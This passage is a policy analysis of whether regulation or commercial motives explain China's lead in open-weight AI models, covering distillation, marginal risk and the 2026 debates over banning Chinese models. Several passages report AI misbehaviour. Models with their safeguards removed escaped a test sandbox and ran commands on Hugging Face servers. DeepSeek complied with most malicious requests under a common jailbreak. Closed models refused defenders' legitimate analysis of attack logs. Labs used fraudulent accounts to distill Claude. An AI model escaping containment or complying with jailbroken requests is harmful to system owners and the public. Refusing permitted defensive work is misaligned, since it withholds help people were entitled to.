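The firm could fairly object that the $50 million figure is too low. If a law made developers liable for catastrophes that other people caused with their models, the cost might be $500 million, and a 10% chance of that would be enough to stop the chipmaker too. A small company might also fear a lawsuit it would probably win, because it couldn't afford the defense. So a threat can matter a good deal, but its actual effect depends on how many developers were close enough to deciding the other way for it to change their decision, and nobody seems to have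 measured that.

### What developers have said

The most useful evidence would be an example of a developer who planned to publish a model but held it back because of American regulation. Ramaswamy and Perault write that uncertainty deterred "some developers" but don't name one. They quote Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, who compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. His comparison explains well why SB 1047 would have been hard to obey, but in the quoted passage he doesn't say that Stability withheld anything.

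The firm has blamed federal policy as well. The summary of *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) refers to executive orders that "chilled innovation". President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. It didn't prevent them from publishing their models, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

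Meta has given clear testimony of this kind, but about Europe. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. This shows that regulatory uncertainty can change a release even without a ban. But Meta still released the models elsewhere, so the supply of American open models outside Europe hardly changed.

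OpenAI and Anthropic have long argued that their models are too capable to release openly, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Keeping the weights also lets them control safety measures, access and prices. Companies have an obvious interest in stressing safety over prices, but fear of regulation isn't prominent in either company's explanation.

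The timing of Meta's retreat from open models also weakens a16z's argument. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, while SB 1047 was moving through the legislature and Meta was lobbying against it. The retreat began a year later, on July 30, 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. The White House had endorsed open models in its Action Plan a week earlier. If regulation had been the main obstacle, Meta should have been growing more open by then.

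OpenAI's behavior fits the firm's account better. It released GPT-OSS, its first open language models since 2019, in August 2025, after the political mood had become more favorable to open models. But the release also followed DeepSeek's success, and Sam Altman had said that January that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy. OpenAI could have been responding to competition, friendlier politics or both.

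### Other reasons for the shortage of American open models

The simplest alternative explanation is financial. Ramaswamy and Perault cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $25 billion. They use this estimate to argue for openness, but most of those savings would be revenue lost to sellers. A company that has spent billions on training has a strong reason to keep its models closed, even if lawmakers never propose restricting open models.

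Meta was the exception because it didn't sell access to its models. Zuckerberg explained in 2024 that publishing Llama wouldn't undercut Meta's revenue the way publishing a model would undercut a closed provider's. American leadership in open models therefore depended heavily on Meta's business plan. Casado and colleagues describe open source as a business strategy as well as an ideology, and a company can abandon a strategy that is no longer profitable.

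Many of the open models that American companies did release were less attractive than the Chinese ones because they were smaller or had stricter licenses. The larger GPT-OSS model has 117 billion parameters, against 671 billion for DeepSeek's R1. Llama's license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and Google's terms for its early Gemma models let it restrict how people used them. R1 came with the much looser MIT license. Lawyers' concerns about liability may have had some influence on the American terms, but the Llama clause looks designed to keep Meta's largest rivals from using its work for free.

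Chinese developers have their own reasons to publish their models. Webster writes that DeepSeek's fame showed other startups how an open release attracts investors and talent, and that people who build on Qwen may buy more of Alibaba's cloud services. Chinese companies also have too few advanced chips to serve large numbers of users while training their next models, and publishing the weights lets other people run the models on their own hardware. If that motive is important, American controls on chip exports probably did help China's open models, but those controls are a different policy from the one a16z blames.

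State support adds to these motives. A 2017 national plan called for "open source and openness", and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to support open-source AI communities. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023, a month before the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and half a year before SB 1047. Chinese companies began publishing open models while an American company, Meta, was still publishing the leading ones.

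These causes are compatible with a16z's explanation. A startup with little money, an uncertain business and a proposed law to worry about could have kept its models closed for all three reasons. But a16z wrote in April 2026 that Trump's support and the absence of calls for bans in Congress now gave developers confidence to build open models. Chinese models kept gaining users for months after that. Training takes time, so some lag is reasonable, but we would expect the gap to continue if the causes were commercial.

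### What Kimi K3 can show

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. It topped coding leaderboards within a day. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and co-chair of his science and technology council, said it showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy instead. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, questioned why American companies were spending about $1 trillion when China was spending so much less.

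K3 doesn't show which of them was right. Like R1, it shows that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier, but not that regulation held back any American developer. The Trump administration offered another explanation, that Moonshot had copied from American models, but researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, said there was no evidence for this.

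The argument that followed lends some support to the idea that legal uncertainty deters people. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy and another former Trump adviser, predicted that the administration would create regulatory risk around Chinese open models, and that the uncertainty alone would keep most American companies from using them. He later said this was a forecast, not a recommendation. Sacks called using uncertainty as a weapon unacceptable. Neither man seems to have doubted that it would deter companies. But they were arguing about companies that use models, and those companies can often avoid legal trouble by switching to another model. A developer deciding whether to publish a model may have its whole business plan at stake, so uncertainty alone might not deter it.

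### Whether China would keep filling the gap

a16z's warning about the future is stronger than its account of the past. Even if the threat of restriction did little to create China's lead, an actual American ban on open releases would remove most of the competition and leave Chinese companies as the main source of new open models. That holds only as long as Beijing lets them publish.

On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster warns against reading this as a promise. Xi's next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable, and Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. The government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would make it do so, because the state already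 watches online life closely, but he thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests might.

On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and promises simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

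The exemption protects models that are already out better than it protects future ones. If a company needs even a simplified license to publish a new model, officials could refuse it. They might approve smaller models and hold back the strongest. In that case, an American ban would not have the result a16z predicts. Developers everywhere would have old open weights, minor new ones and closed services, and China would gain less from the absence of American competition.

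## Whether open releases also help China, and whether to restrict Chinese models

a16z's fourth premise is that restrictions on release buy too little security to justify their cost. Its opponents think that American open releases help China directly. In July 2025, just after the AI Action Plan endorsed open models, Democratic senators including Chuck Schumer, Mark Warner and Elizabeth Warren told the commerce secretary that restricting American open models was another way to hold back Chinese AI, according to Axios' *Democrats denounce AI chip sales to China* (2025).

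Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone, including allies, universities, the Chinese army and criminal gangs. The developer can't recall them if a danger turns up later, and anyone who downloads them can strip out the safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private can ban a customer it catches planning an attack. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at chokepoints that a government still controls.

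a16z accepts much of this. In July 2026 it signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), whose signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They dispute only that prohibition is the right response.

### Chinese military use of Llama

Reuters reported the best-known case in November 2024. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had retrained an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. They wrote that it beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't say how they had measured this or whether the army had put it into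 service.

Meta's license prohibited military use, and Meta called the project unauthorized. It also said the model was outdated and its role irrelevant given China's own spending on AI. Within days, Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies and their contractors.

ChatBIT shows that a license can't keep weights away from a foreign army. It is weak evidence that Llama gave that army an advantage, because the model was small even for 2024 and the training set was tiny. A Chinese military laboratory has even less use for Llama now that the best open models are Chinese. An American release would help it today only if the model were better than anything Chinese companies have published, or could do something their models can't do well.

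### Secrecy and criminal law

Horowitz replies that American labs could never have kept their work secret from China. If he is right, closing a model withholds it from everyone except China, the country the secrecy was meant to stop. His view gained some support in January 2026, when a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. But Ding took documents about chips and data centers, not the weights of a finished model.

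Chinese developers' conduct also counts against the strongest version of the claim. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A company that already had Claude's weights wouldn't have needed the accounts. Chinese intelligence might hold stolen weights without sharing them, but even then only one government would have them, whereas publishing the weights would also make them available to any criminal.

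The firm also proposes punishing harmful use instead of regulating development. That works reasonably well against fraud, where the police can often find the offender and a court can order compensation for the victim, but badly against a foreign intelligence service or an attack so destructive that punishment afterward would do little good. a16z can fairly respond that an American ban on releases wouldn't stop these attackers either, since they could download a Chinese model. The marginal risk of an American release is how much it adds to what they already have.

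### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

The idea can be written as a subtraction:

*marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it doesn't*

Attackers can do harm without the new weights, because they still have search engines, ordinary hacking tools, closed models that can be tricked and open models that others have published. A model that explains how to write a phishing email has almost no marginal risk, however much harm phishing does, because criminals could write the emails anyway.

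The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used this approach in its July 2024 report, which President Biden's executive order on AI had requested. The report compared open weights with closed models and with other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open models of the day or to rule out restrictions forever. It recommended collecting evidence, evaluating it against set thresholds and being ready to act. Ramaswamy and Perault rely on the decision not to restrict, but the monitoring was meant to show when that decision should change.

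The approach still makes sense in late 2026, and for most releases it favors a16z. An American model no better than Kimi K3 would add very little risk, since anyone can download K3. A model well ahead of the open frontier would add more. Publishing the weights of the best closed American model, for example, would give everyone abilities that open models might not reach for months. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Based on that lag, a ban on American frontier releases would delay the spread of such abilities by about half a year if Chinese companies kept publishing, and longer if Beijing stopped them.

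A lag of half a year can matter. In July 2026, OpenAI turned off its models' safeguards for an internal test, and the models chained together several unknown software flaws, escaped the test environment and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expects open models to manage such an attack before long, and cites research from May on how quickly people can remove their safeguards. If the lag the institute measured held for this kind of attack, open models would reach that level between about November 2026 and February 2027. These dates are only a rough guide, because one of OpenAI's models was unreleased and the institute measured the lag on other tasks.

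Safeguards on Chinese models may already be weak. In its September 2025 report, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its refusals, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

The Hugging Face attack also gave a16z's side its best example. The company's staff tried to analyze the intrusion with closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then ran Z.ai's open model GLM 5.2 on their own hardware. According to Uren, it helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Open weights do help defenders when closed models refuse their requests, although closed developers could also solve this by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions.

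Defense may be much harder in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defenses would take years even in the best case. Nobody has settled whether open weights help attackers or defenders more across all these fields. The NTIA's conclusion was about the models of 2024, so it doesn't answer the question for models that break into other companies' servers.

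Judging each release by the danger it adds can also let the total danger keep growing, because every new open model passes if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. To avoid this, a government would have to limit models' absolute abilities, as the NTIA's thresholds could have done, and persuade China to observe the limit too.

### Distillation

Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities even when its weights are private. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can reproduce much of what the stronger model does for far less than it would cost to discover the same methods alone. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms.

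In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mainly Chinese entities of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). On July 22 he said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Kratsios cited government information but didn't publish it, and outside researchers said they saw no evidence. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whose employer would gain from the accusation, wrote that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation.

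More recent reporting suggests that distillation does matter to some degree. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new defenses in October, including limits on how users can alter a conversation's history. Z.ai then missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next flagship, and a person familiar with the matter blamed increasingly effective safeguards in part, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This explanation comes from a single anonymous source and concerns only one model. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November and claimed that it matched models three or four times its size.

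This evidence supports a16z's argument in one respect. If a rival can copy much of a closed model by asking it questions, a ban on publishing weights protects less than its supporters hope. Amodei himself thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it.

If Chinese open models depend partly on American closed ones, China's position as the supplier of the "default layer" is less secure than a16z suggests, and American companies can weaken it by guarding access to their models. An American company that published a frontier model would give up that protection, because it can't block accounts or limit questions when the model runs on somebody else's servers. So open releases could help Chinese developers catch up even if no army used the weights.

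The July letter's signatories defended distillation as a widely used technique and asked the government to distinguish it from unlawful copying. The rules on distillation also matter to American startups. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an essay from the venture firm Foundation Capital, notes that American labs forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, while Chinese licenses are usually looser. An American startup may therefore have a clearer legal right to train on a Chinese model's outputs than on an American model's.

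### The dispute of July 2026

The debate that summer was mostly about restricting use rather than release. On July 20, days after Moonshot announced K3, Axios reported that the administration was reviving a push to ban leading Chinese models on cybersecurity grounds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were also considering milder measures, such as procurement limits and security warnings. In June, Stan (2026) had reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

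Startups organized first. On July 22, nearly 200 of them, joined by Y Combinator, wrote to President Trump and senior officials through the new Little Tech Association, whose name uses a16z's term for startups. Constantin (2026) reported in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* that they asked for targeted safeguards and warned that a broad ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. That forecast comes from companies the ban would hurt. Many startups could switch to a low-priced closed model that costs more than the Chinese models, but some couldn't afford the increase. Foundation Capital says the cost of running models has already pushed many AI startups' gross margins down to about 45%.

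The larger companies' letter followed on July 24. Its 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and a16z, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", to give startups and researchers more computing power, and to fund shared datasets and testing tools. The letter didn't mention China, so a company could sign it to support American open models without defending Chinese ones.

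OpenAI and Google, both absent at first, signed over the weekend. By August 3 Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX and DoorDash. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A company's signature is weak evidence of what it wants in private. Foundation Capital, which has a stake in cheap models, repeats reports that OpenAI had lobbied alongside Anthropic against Chinese open models.

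Amodei answered on July 27 in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of his main worries. It wouldn't stop an authoritarian government from secretly training a powerful model for its army, and it wouldn't stop terrorists or criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with weaker models from startups and universities exempt.

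Foundation Capital replied that these demands amount to something close to a ban. That description doesn't fit the first two, which don't limit what an American developer can publish. It fits mandatory testing better. A closed model can pass with its safeguards in place, but testers would have to assume that users will remove an open model's safeguards. The same standard could therefore block open models at the frontier while allowing equally capable closed ones, which would also benefit Anthropic commercially. Amodei answers that testing should establish whether open models are riskier, and he cites research on training methods that might make them safer. If they are riskier, a stricter result for them would be what the test is meant to produce.

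Dean Ball's objection to open models was mainly economic. He called them "inherently decelerationist" because a company has less reason to spend billions on a frontier model if a nearly equal one will soon be free. He feared that the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure, which he called "full AI communism". Stout replies that Linux copied many functions of commercial operating systems without ending investment in software, and that customers will keep paying for frontier models if they are worth more. Ball's worry is still reasonable for models that cost billions to train and lose their lead within months, though so far most spending on Vercel's gateway has stayed with the closed labs. Ball backed away from his forecast of regulatory risk around Chinese models after criticism from Casado and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes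 for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026).

### Whether a16z invited the confusion

Casado complained that people were conflating Chinese AI with open source, and he was right that the two are separate. A company can object to Chinese models and still want American ones to be open, and a rule against DeepSeek need not restrict Llama.

But a16z had spent the previous year arguing for open models by pointing to how many Americans used Chinese ones, and Horowitz had warned that Chinese weights carry Chinese values into whatever people build on them. Someone who accepts both points could easily conclude that Americans should stop using those models.

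Senator Tom Cotton drew nearly that conclusion. In a letter to the commerce secretary on July 29, Cotton (2026) wrote that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models, and asked for a government-wide ban on contractors using them. He cited the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for the figure, but it looks like Casado's estimate without his later correction. Like a16z, Cotton wants foreign customers to build on American models, so that the United States can set "standards, norms, and dependencies", and wants the government to support an American open ecosystem. He thinks a contractor ban would help by showing demand for American alternatives.

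a16z's replies to restrictions on release don't answer him. A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts wouldn't stop any American from publishing weights, and it might bring American open developers some customers. The better objection is practical: it would raise costs for contractors before American replacements of similar quality existed. Foundation Capital adds that as long as officials talk openly of bans, American open developers must also fear losing their market before their models are ready. That is the firm's old argument about uncertainty, applied to a threat against someone else's models.

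### What the government has done since

The administration has restricted federal use of Chinese models and China's access to chips, but not private use of the models. On July 24, the day of the industry letter, Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying and remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built with its models. The government published the order only on October 20, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order lets agencies request exceptions and doesn't cover national security systems, though Cotton notes that the Pentagon already barred DeepSeek for itself and its contractors. It also doesn't cover models from Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai.

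Zhou found that, as of mid-October, Washington had put no Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation. It added seven companies in November, but these were Megaspeed and others in Southeast Asia that officials suspected might divert advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

The measure most likely to affect Chinese open models is a Commerce Department rule that covers chips rather than model weights. Since November 19, it has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers abroad that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according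 to people who spoke to The Business Times. The rule is close to what Amodei asked for, and it slows Chinese developers without limiting American ones. It also leaves Kimi K3 and every other published model available to anyone.

Banning private use would be legally difficult. Stout explains that putting a company on the Entity List wouldn't prevent anyone from downloading its published model. A ban under the president's emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts used to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout thinks rules aimed at services and transactions would stand a better chance in court. Such rules could make it harder for a cloud company to offer Kimi K3 to customers, but a business could keep running its own copy on its own servers.
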